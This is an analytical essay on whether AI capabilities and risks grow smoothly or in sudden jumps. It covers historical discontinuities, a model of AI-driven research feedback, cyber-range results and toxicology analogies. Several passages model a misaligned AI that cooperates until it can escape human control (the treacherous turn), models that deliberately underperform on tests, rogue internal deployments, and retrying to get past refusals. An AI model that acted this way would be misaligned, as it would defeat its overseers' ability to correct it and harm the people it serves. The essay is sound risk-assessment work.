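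Aviation records show both smooth progress and a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found that airspeed records rose fairly smoothly between 1903 and 1976, with only one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. But the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed without stopping, about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough to compete with ships.

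AI Impacts collected inventions that might have caused jumps, found data on related measures, and extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential. It then calculated how many years early each new result came. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, that rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the result came 95 years early. The group called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result departed from it.

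AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found 63 events that caused jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Ten of these events, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons, caused large, robust jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but the average chance of one in a given trend was only 0.1 percent a year.

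Some of these jumps could have been predicted. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and Grace notes that anyone watching both trends could have forecast that delivery speed would jump once rockets gained enough range.

Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. The physics of critical mass partly explains this jump, but a participant in the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that learning to produce enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the progress. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier explosives research. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost per unit of explosive power.

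The survey gives some support to Christiano's idea that progress is smoother on things people are directly trying to improve. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years. But the image data covered only a few years, and Grace lists the effect of direct effort as a question for further study.

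AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its one-third figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had shown a big discontinuity and guessed that about 4 of those would count as large and robust on a closer look, which gave a base rate of roughly 10 percent over a technology's lifetime. He raised this to about 30 percent for AI, but admitted that the adjustment was not principled. His count of discontinuities may also be too high. AI Impacts had investigated eight of his technologies and found discontinuities in only three, while he had marked seven of the eight as plausibly having big ones.

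Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes large jumps in AI look small, because AI has been improving so fast. One commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret project that spent a trillion dollars on a model when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI training compute had been growing, that ten-thousandfold leap would put the project slightly less than four years ahead. It would surprise everyone else, but it would not count as even a moderate jump under AI Impacts' ten-year rule. A low historical base rate of jumps is therefore less reassuring for AI than for bridges or ships.

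### DeepMind's continuity assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that at least matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually.

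"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" argues that if AI went in one step from current chatbots to systems that could replace all human economic activity, developers would very likely miss some major problem. It adds that AI progress doesn't appear to be that discontinuous. If this is right, developers can test safety methods on each generation and prepare for the next few increases in scale, without having to protect against arbitrarily powerful AI.

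The assumption does not limit how much AI can progress in a month, so people could have almost no extra time even if it holds. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will automate research and set off runaway growth, leaving very little time to notice problems and respond. If AI did most of the research, research effort could itself grow explosively, and DeepMind's "next few increases in scale" might all come within months.

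### When AI does AI research

A simple model shows when such a feedback would speed up and when it would fade. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S allows the same chips to do twice as much research. Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. The feedback then has three steps:

1. AI systems produce research at a rate proportional to S.
2. The research adds to everything discovered so far. Each time the total doubles, S doubles q times. A low q means that further improvements are hard to find.
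3. The higher S speeds up research, and the process repeats.

These steps give the equation

growth rate of S = B × S^(1 − 1/q)

where B is a positive constant. If q is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If q is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows down. At exactly 1, growth stays at the same rate. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/q − 1) times as long as the one before.

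The table follows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months. The figures are calculated from the equation and are not forecasts.

| | q = 0.8 | q = 1 | q = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the 5th doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for the 10th doubling | 29 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Total time for 10 doublings | 12 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| Total time for 20 doublings | 82 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |

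With q at 1.25, the equation has software reaching infinity after just under four years. That can't happen, so q would have to fall as software neared its limits. Even so, software could improve about a thousandfold in the first 2.9 years and another thousandfold in the next nine months, without a jump anywhere in the curve.

The threshold in this model is at q = 1, rather than at a point along the growth path. Growth eventually explodes if q is above 1 and never does if q is below it. The multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold, but neutron generations pass in a fraction of a second, while AI software takes months to double. Ten doublings take 62 months with q at 0.99 and 58 months with q at 1.01, so someone watching for five years could hardly tell the two apart. A fast takeoff therefore requires q to be well above 1, not just slightly above it.

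Nobody has measured q for research done entirely by AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after AI had fully automated AI research, even with no new hardware.

An important objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. A thousand times as many AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. If research output is proportional to S^a, where a is below 1 when chips hold research back, the growth rate becomes B × S^(a − 1/q). Growth then accelerates only if a is greater than 1/q, which is 0.8 when q is 1.25. If a were 0.5, growth would slow, with each doubling taking 23 percent longer than the last.

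Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continued, the same chips could run more and more experiments, which would keep *a* closer to 1 in the model. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because some questions may be answerable only with very large training runs.

The value of a can also reflect partial automation of research. While people do all the research, better AI software does little to speed it up, so a is close to zero. As AI takes over more of the work, a rises, and once it passes 1/q, the feedback can keep growth accelerating by itself. If a rises gradually, the growth rate doesn't jump at this threshold, so developers could cross it without seeing anything unusual on a chart of capability.

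AI Impacts points out that positive feedbacks are common but very rarely become fast or strong enough to dominate the world, so we need a special reason to expect this one to do so. A value of q well above 1, with enough compute for experiments, would be such a reason. Davidson's earlier model, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even assuming continuous progress, he estimated about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 60 percent chance that it would last less than five.

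### Would a speed-up amount to a jump?

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would not by itself show that the feedback can sustain itself. If AI tools made researchers twice as productive and then stopped improving, the pace of progress would double only once. If the feedback were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even after AI stopped taking over more of the work. Comparing the pace in two periods can't distinguish these cases, but comparing it across several might.

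A faster pace differs from a jump, although the two often occur together. In AI Impacts' survey, 15 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace cautions that this was a quick observation and needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Researchers disagree about where the feedback will lead. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar gradual path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally completes whole research cycles without people. Their predictions diverged after that point. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, who may know more about the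 latest systems but also have a stake in their success. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and 10 of those came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

The interviews also suggest how gradual progress could shock everyone outside the companies. Of the 20 researchers who took a clear position, half expected AI companies to keep models that could speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. If a company's software became twice as good every six months and it released nothing for two years, its next public model could reflect a sixteenfold improvement. Regulators and rival developers might see this as a single jump, even though the company's staff would have seen all four doublings.

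## Can steady capability growth produce a sudden rise in danger?

Smooth growth in capability does not guarantee smooth growth in risk. A river can rise a centimetre an hour and flood a town only when it tops the levee. Regulators who could see every step of a company's progress would therefore still not know how fast the danger was growing. Conversely, a company could make a breakthrough overnight, and the harm could take years to build up as customers slowly put the new system to use.

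Sienicki and Sienicki explain why risk doesn't always rise with capability. To cause a catastrophe by itself, an AI system would need capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They don't claim that every catastrophe requires all of these, since people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. But because risk depends on more than capability, a company can raise it without making a model more capable, for example by connecting an existing model to a power grid. A far more capable model with no outside access might add very little risk.

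### Attacks in which every step must work

If an attack has 20 steps and each works independently with probability p, the whole attack works with probability p²⁰. The same formula gives the exact-match score on 20-token answers. Researchers can choose to give partial credit on a benchmark, but an intruder who completes only 19 of the 20 steps gets none of the data, so the all-or-nothing result is what matters in a real attack.

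| Chance that each step works | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

With one try per step, raising the success rate of each step from 80 to 90 percent makes the attack about ten times as likely to work. The consequences of a failed step matter as much as skill does. At 80 percent per step, allowing a second try at each step raises the attack's chance of success from 1 percent to 44 percent. An attacker can keep retrying on a network that nobody monitors, but may get only one try if a failed step alerts a security team.

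When an attack requires a chain of steps, the chance of completing it can rise steeply without a sudden jump. If each generation of models halves the error rate, starting from 20 percent per step, the chance of completing a 20-step attack goes from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and then 78 percent. Anyone who tested every generation would notice the rise early, provided they ran enough attempts. At the 1 percent stage, ten attempts would all fail about 89 percent of the time.

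The steps in a real attack are not independent, and this can make the curve flatter or steeper. If 19 steps are easy and one is hard, the attack succeeds about as often as the hard step does, so the danger rises no faster than the model's skill at that step. But if a model lacks a skill that several steps need, it will fail every time until it learns that skill, and may then succeed nearly every time.

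### Contests with defenders

Whether a step works also depends on the defender. Suppose an attacker and a defender compete in many small rounds, such as races to find each new flaw in a network, and whoever wins most rounds gains control.

| Attacker's chance in each round | Wins most of 101 rounds | Wins most of 1,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |

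The attacker improves by only 10 points per round, but over 1,001 rounds that is enough to turn near-certain defeat into near-certain victory. The outcome depends on one side's lead over the other. If both sides improve at the same pace, capability can grow enormously without changing who wins, but the outcome can then flip within months if one side pulls slightly ahead.

Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability–control gap as the difference between what AI can do and what people can control. They caution that neither capability nor control has an agreed scale.

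Few real contests are this decisive. Attackers and defenders have fought over computer networks for decades without either side winning outright, and a defender who loses a round can often repair the damage before the next. The model fits better when winning early rounds gives an advantage in later ones, or when there is no second contest. A struggle between people and a misaligned AI system over control of that system might fit the model better for these reasons.

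### When a misaligned system could win

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes a possibility he calls the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI system cooperates while it is weak, because its developers would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It stops cooperating once it is strong enough to overcome its developers' control, so a small gain in capability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

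A simple decision model shows how a small gain in capability can cause a sudden rise in danger. Let q be the chance that an attempt to escape human control would succeed. Suppose the system values success at 1, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at v. If it maximises expected value, it will attempt to escape when q is greater than v. With v at 0.9, the system cooperates at q = 0.89 and makes its attempt at q = 0.91. The chance of a successful escape jumps from zero to 91 percent over a change in ability that few tests could detect. Unlike the steep rise in the chain, this is a true jump, because the system either makes the attempt or doesn't.

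Good behaviour below the switching point is weak evidence of safety, since an aligned system would behave the same way. But the model makes strong assumptions, and relaxing them would give operators some warning. A system whose developer is about to retrain or replace it has little to gain by waiting. Its v might be 0.1, so it would act while it still had close to a 90 percent chance of failing, and its operators would probably see the failure. A system might also misjudge its chances and act too early.

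Perrier's toy model suggests that such errors could push a system past the critical value even if it is safe on average, because the parameter that drives the jump fluctuates at random. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the chance of being past that value at a given moment is 2 percent when the average is two standard deviations below it, 16 percent when it is one standard deviation below, and 50 percent when the average reaches it. Across many AI systems with independent errors, the share past the critical value would rise gradually instead of jumping. Copies of one model might all make the same error, though, in which case the share would still jump.

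There is some evidence that AI has passed through a clumsy stage, as Kulveit's argument for intermediate systems would predict. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarises that work, the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR also analysed 44 incidents of misalignment.

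The incidents people noticed provide little evidence about any system that was holding back. Alignment tests can't easily fill this gap either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests. Evaluators can instead ask whether a system would succeed if it tried. The answer doesn't depend on the system's goals, although a system could still mislead evaluators by deliberately performing badly.

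### The hacking tests of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has recorded a real case of a very steep rise. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it.

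*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test, in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version finished it in 6. If the steps were independent, raising the success rate on each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would be enough to double the completion rate. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on an industrial network that no model had beaten before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones two or three times in ten, depending on the report.

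The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that one generation of OpenAI's models never solved it and the next solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

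| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The two Astra models have the same success rate, but the newer one needed less than half the time and money. A pass-or-fail test doesn't show this kind of improvement on tasks that models already pass, or improvement on tasks they still fail. The improvement matters for risk because $10,000 would pay for about 23 break-ins at the older model's median cost and 59 at the newer model's.

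Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it, so a failed step did little more than delay the models. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started like an intruder who already had a foothold but no passwords. If the error affected Sol's runs too, it can't explain why Sol failed.

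The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, and thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's true success rate may therefore have been low rather than zero. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time will fail ten runs in a row about a third of the time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 76 percent.

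If a task has 20 independent steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 89 to 98.6 percent would raise its success rate on the whole task from 10 to 76 percent. The jump could therefore happen without any single skill appearing suddenly. But the error rate per step would have had to fall about eightfold in one generation, so even this explanation requires very fast progress.

### Did partial progress give warning?

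The same change of generation produced a large but less dramatic gain on a graded test run by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for Sol. These figures alone would have shown that hacking ability was growing fast, but not that the success rate on Zero Energy would rise from 0 to 100 percent.

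Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found, and concluded that Sol had not reached a new threshold. Forecasters who extended that trend by one generation would have underestimated the next generation.

A more specific warning came from testing Astra itself. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the unreleased model meeting its "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. A model can meet this threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". The warning came months before the institute published its results, but it depended on access to a model that outsiders could not yet test.

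The institute had followed every stage of this progress and was still surprised. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to hold for much longer. Partial progress showed that stronger hacking ability was coming, but not which generation would have it.

### What can slow the harm down

A sudden gain in ability, such as Astra's, does not have to cause an equally sudden rise in harm. Several barriers can limit the harm, though some are more reliable than others.

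Slow adoption protects against harms that need widespread use, such as accidents in hospitals or dependence on systems that nobody can check. If 1 percent of hospitals adopt a faulty system each month, accidents will increase gradually even though the fault was there from the first day. But slow adoption does not protect against a single attacker who adopts the technology immediately. AI companies also use their own models before anyone else does, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from outside use of misaligned models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

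A developer can restrict access instead. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to critical industry partners because of its hacking ability. But ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that by early May the AI Security Institute had measured the same level of skill in GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the hardest hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. One company's restriction therefore limits access to a capability only until a rival with a looser policy catches up, which in this case took weeks.

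Safeguards can limit what people do with a model after its release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But an attacker can try again. If refusals were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra at least once, and would almost certainly get past Sol. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users more closely, which makes repeated attempts riskier for them.

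Some evidence suggests that safeguards stop real misuse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. But safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse. A trick that defeats a safeguard for every request would remove its protection all at once, and the risk it had been holding down could then jump.

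Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI has trained a version of its model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find unknown software flaws, which it does better than the general version. This could help a great deal, because defence also depends on every step succeeding. If a network has 100 possible openings and its owner closes each with 99 percent reliability, the chance that all are closed is 37 percent. At 99.9 percent reliability, it is 90 percent. But defenders need time to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it.

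Where they apply, physical bottlenecks are probably the most dependable check on a sudden rise in danger. A model may be able to design a dangerous virus quickly, but someone still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. Sienicki and Sienicki add that anyone who argues that humans could go extinct has to explain why people around the world, living in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. Physical bottlenecks weaken as laboratories become automated or as AI gives unskilled people better instructions. They offer little protection against hacking, where the median successful attack in the Zero Energy tests cost a few hundred dollars or less.

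Several weak barriers can together form a strong one, but they can also make the eventual rise in danger steeper. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if five independent barriers all fail. The chance that all five fail is about 3 percent if each fails half the time, and about 59 percent if each fails 90 percent of the time. If every barrier weakened gradually, the result would therefore look like a long period of safety followed by a rapid rise in danger.

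### When limited ability is the main protection

The last barrier is that AI systems may not yet be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

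In its review, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and based on examples withheld from the public, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR described its review as relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

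A low risk rating based on a model's limited capability does not carry over to the next model unless somebody shows that the next model is limited too. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 30 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it, and a 1 percent chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If these are independent, the risk is 0.03 percent. If the chance that it is capable enough rises to 50 percent and the others stay the same, the risk rises 50-fold, to 1.5 percent.

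It has become harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on limited capabilities in agreeing with that earlier report. But when METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still believed Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and the gain over earlier models looked roughly on trend.

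By November the margin seemed smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research.

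In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has severe, undetected misalignment. As models become more capable, a low rating will have to depend more on those safeguards and on evidence that the models are aligned, which is where METR found Anthropic's case weakest.

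## Do many separate danger points add up to a smooth curve?

Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control could become dangerous at different levels of capability. If each danger rises steeply but at a different point, the total risk could still rise smoothly. AI risk as a whole might therefore have no sharp threshold, even if a particular attack can go from impossible to easy within one generation of models.

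Differences between attackers spread the danger points out further, because the same attack has a different threshold for each attacker. A team of expert hackers may need only a little help from AI to break into a hospital's network, while a beginner needs a model that can do nearly all the work.

### A sum of steps

A simple model gives each danger its own logistic curve and adds the curves up:

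H(c) = s₁σ((c − c₁)/w₁) + s₂σ((c − c₂)/w₂) + … + sₙσ((c − cₙ)/wₙ)

H(c) is the total hazard at capability c, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. For the first danger, c₁ is the location of the step, w₁ is its width, and s₁ is its size, meaning the hazard the danger adds once it is fully present. The terms have to be hazard rates or expected harms, because probabilities don't simply add. If twenty independent dangers each have a 5 percent chance of happening, those chances sum to 100 percent, but the chance that at least one happens is 64 percent.

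Suppose there are 20 dangers, each contributing 5 percent of the final hazard, with steps every 5 points from 2.5 to 97.5 on a 100-point test. Every step has a width of 0.5, so each danger goes from 10 to 90 percent of its full size within 2.2 points. The total hazard takes 80 points to go from 10 to 90 percent. Now suppose the danger at 52.5 contributes 60 percent of the final hazard and the other 19 share the remaining 40 percent equally.

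| Test score | Hazard with 20 equal steps | Hazard with one step of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 13% |
| 45 | 45% | 19% |
| 50 | 50% | 21% |
| 55 | 55% | 81% |
| 70 | 70% | 87% |

With equal steps, the curve is a staircase up close, but no step is higher than 5 percent. This limit would hold even if every step were a true jump, provided that no two fell at the same score. With one large step, the curve has a cliff again. The hazard would rise by about 2 percentage points for every 5 points of test score until it almost quadrupled between 50 and 55. Before that jump, an evaluator might conclude that danger rises slowly.

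### Individual thresholds in toxicology

Toxicologists use the same mathematics to explain why a poison can have a threshold for each person but none for a population. *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve* credits the idea to Chester Bliss, who realised that differences in susceptibility produce a cumulative response. Each person has a tolerance, the dose at which they become ill, so the share of people who are ill at a given dose is the share whose tolerance is at or below it. If tolerances follow a bell curve with an average of 50 milligrams and a standard deviation of 10, then 16 percent of people are ill at 40 milligrams, 50 percent at 50 and 84 percent at 60.

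In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency and Johns Hopkins University brought 17 experts together to discuss how to estimate the effects of low doses. In *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, White, Cote and colleagues (2008) note that studies of large populations show no evident threshold for ozone, lead, second-hand smoke or radiation. They think this is partly because people differ, and partly because pollutants add to disease already under way, so some people are so close to their threshold that a very small dose takes them over it. Almost all participants preferred to assume a straight line with no threshold unless there was good evidence against it. A small minority had reservations, because bodies can repair some damage.

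A smooth curve doesn't have to be a straight line, though. In the bell-curve example, only about 0.1 percent of people are ill at 20 milligrams, so the curve is almost flat there, but it is steep around 50. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* also traces the population curve to differences between people, but it rejects the straight line as a general rule. Spreading out the thresholds therefore removes the jump, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be much danger at low levels to learn from.

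A smooth curve also doesn't prove that there are many thresholds underneath. *Challenges in defining thresholds for health effects* describes a traditional alternative for cancer, in which illness depends on chance "hits" accumulating in a cell. Average curves can also hide large differences. In *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces*, researchers simulated four cell populations whose sensitivity varied in different ways, and the average responses were practically indistinguishable. The differences became clear only when the researchers counted how many cells had passed a given level of response. Similarly, one would have to track each AI danger separately to learn whether a smooth total contained a few steep rises.

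### Separate skills in language models

Language models may provide a precedent from AI itself. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful skills first, and the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned n skills still does badly on predictions that need any of the others. Adding up the shares of those missing skills gives

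remaining loss ∝ n^(−α)

where the remaining loss is the part of the prediction error that more learning could remove. Each skill arrives all at once, but the total follows a smooth scaling law.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial problem made of 500 tasks. In each task, a small neural network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, at different times, while their average loss fell smoothly.

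The evidence from real language models was weaker. In the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions use many skills, or that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They add that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

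Pythia's loss fell with a scaling exponent α of about 0.083. If the theory is right, the most useful skill accounts for about 8 percent of the removable loss and the tenth for less than 1 percent, so no single skill causes a sharp drop in loss. But this depends on models learning the most useful skills first. No similar rule makes the largest dangers appear first, so the biggest increase in risk could come last.

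Later work supports parts of the theory and questions others. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separated the loss into components and found sudden improvements at points where the ordinary loss curve was smooth. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent, and notes that the skills researchers extract from models often make no sense to people. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the theory, using it to derive a formula in which model size and the amount of distinct training text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn.

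The clearest demonstration is by Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 64 tasks and found that the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical task. They then trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining a unique part with a part shared by several tasks. On one task, the network learned the unique part, stalled at a partial score, and improved sharply when it learned the shared part. Any other task for which the network lacked only that shared part would improve at the same moment, so the average can still change sharply when tasks depend on the same part. They have not yet tested their account on large language models.

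Smooth scaling laws can also be explained without separate skills. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* presents a theory in which models learn discrete skills when the data form separate clusters, and gradually improve an approximation when the data form one continuous structure. The quantization model therefore shows that many small steps can produce a smooth curve, but not that the curve developers observe arises this way.

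### Adding up the harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues have made one of the most explicit attempts to carry out such a sum for AI risk. They estimate the expected harm from each type of attack, or pathway, with and without AI, and add up the differences:

extra harm = Σ (harm with AI − harm without AI)

Their cyber model has ten pathways, ranging from phishing by unskilled criminals to the compromise of a whole country's systems. Without AI, these cause an estimated $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For ransomware against large companies, the model assumes 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of damage per success. AI adds 10 percent more attempts, each with a 60 percent chance of success, which was Claude Mythos Preview's completion rate on the hacking test The Last Ones. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12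 billion a year.

The results below assume that anyone can use the AI through a public service.

| Extra harm per year | No model finishes The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (2 of 10 runs) | Mythos Preview (6 of 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, email fraud, simple malware and small-business ransomware | $49.65 billion | $49.65 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 0 | $6 billion | $18 billion |
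| Elite attacks | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $49.9 billion | $55.9 billion | $67.9 billion |

Success on the hacking test rises from 0 to 60 percent, but total harm rises by only 36 percent. Most of this apparent smoothing comes from the assumptions. The model holds harm from common crime constant across the three columns, and Anterola and colleagues chose the pathways' baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. They describe the dominance of common crime as "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding".

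They also leave out AI's help to defenders, which they think is most advanced against common crime. If defenders cancelled all of the extra harm in the table's first row, the total would increase 73-fold, from $0.25 billion to $18.25 billion, as success on the test rose from zero to 60 percent. The gentle slope therefore depends on a large amount of harm that doesn't change with the ability being tested.

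Anterola and colleagues set their lowest proposed warning level at the first full completion of The Last Ones under fixed conditions. They do not base it on the dollar totals, and they say it would stand even if the harm figures changed.

They could not set a comparable level for biological weapons. Their risk model treats an attack as a chain of stages from planning to release, some of which have alternative routes. But sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers have no record from which to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. Biology also has no equivalent of The Last Ones, a test that covers the whole chain, that independent groups have validated and that AI models have not yet mastered.

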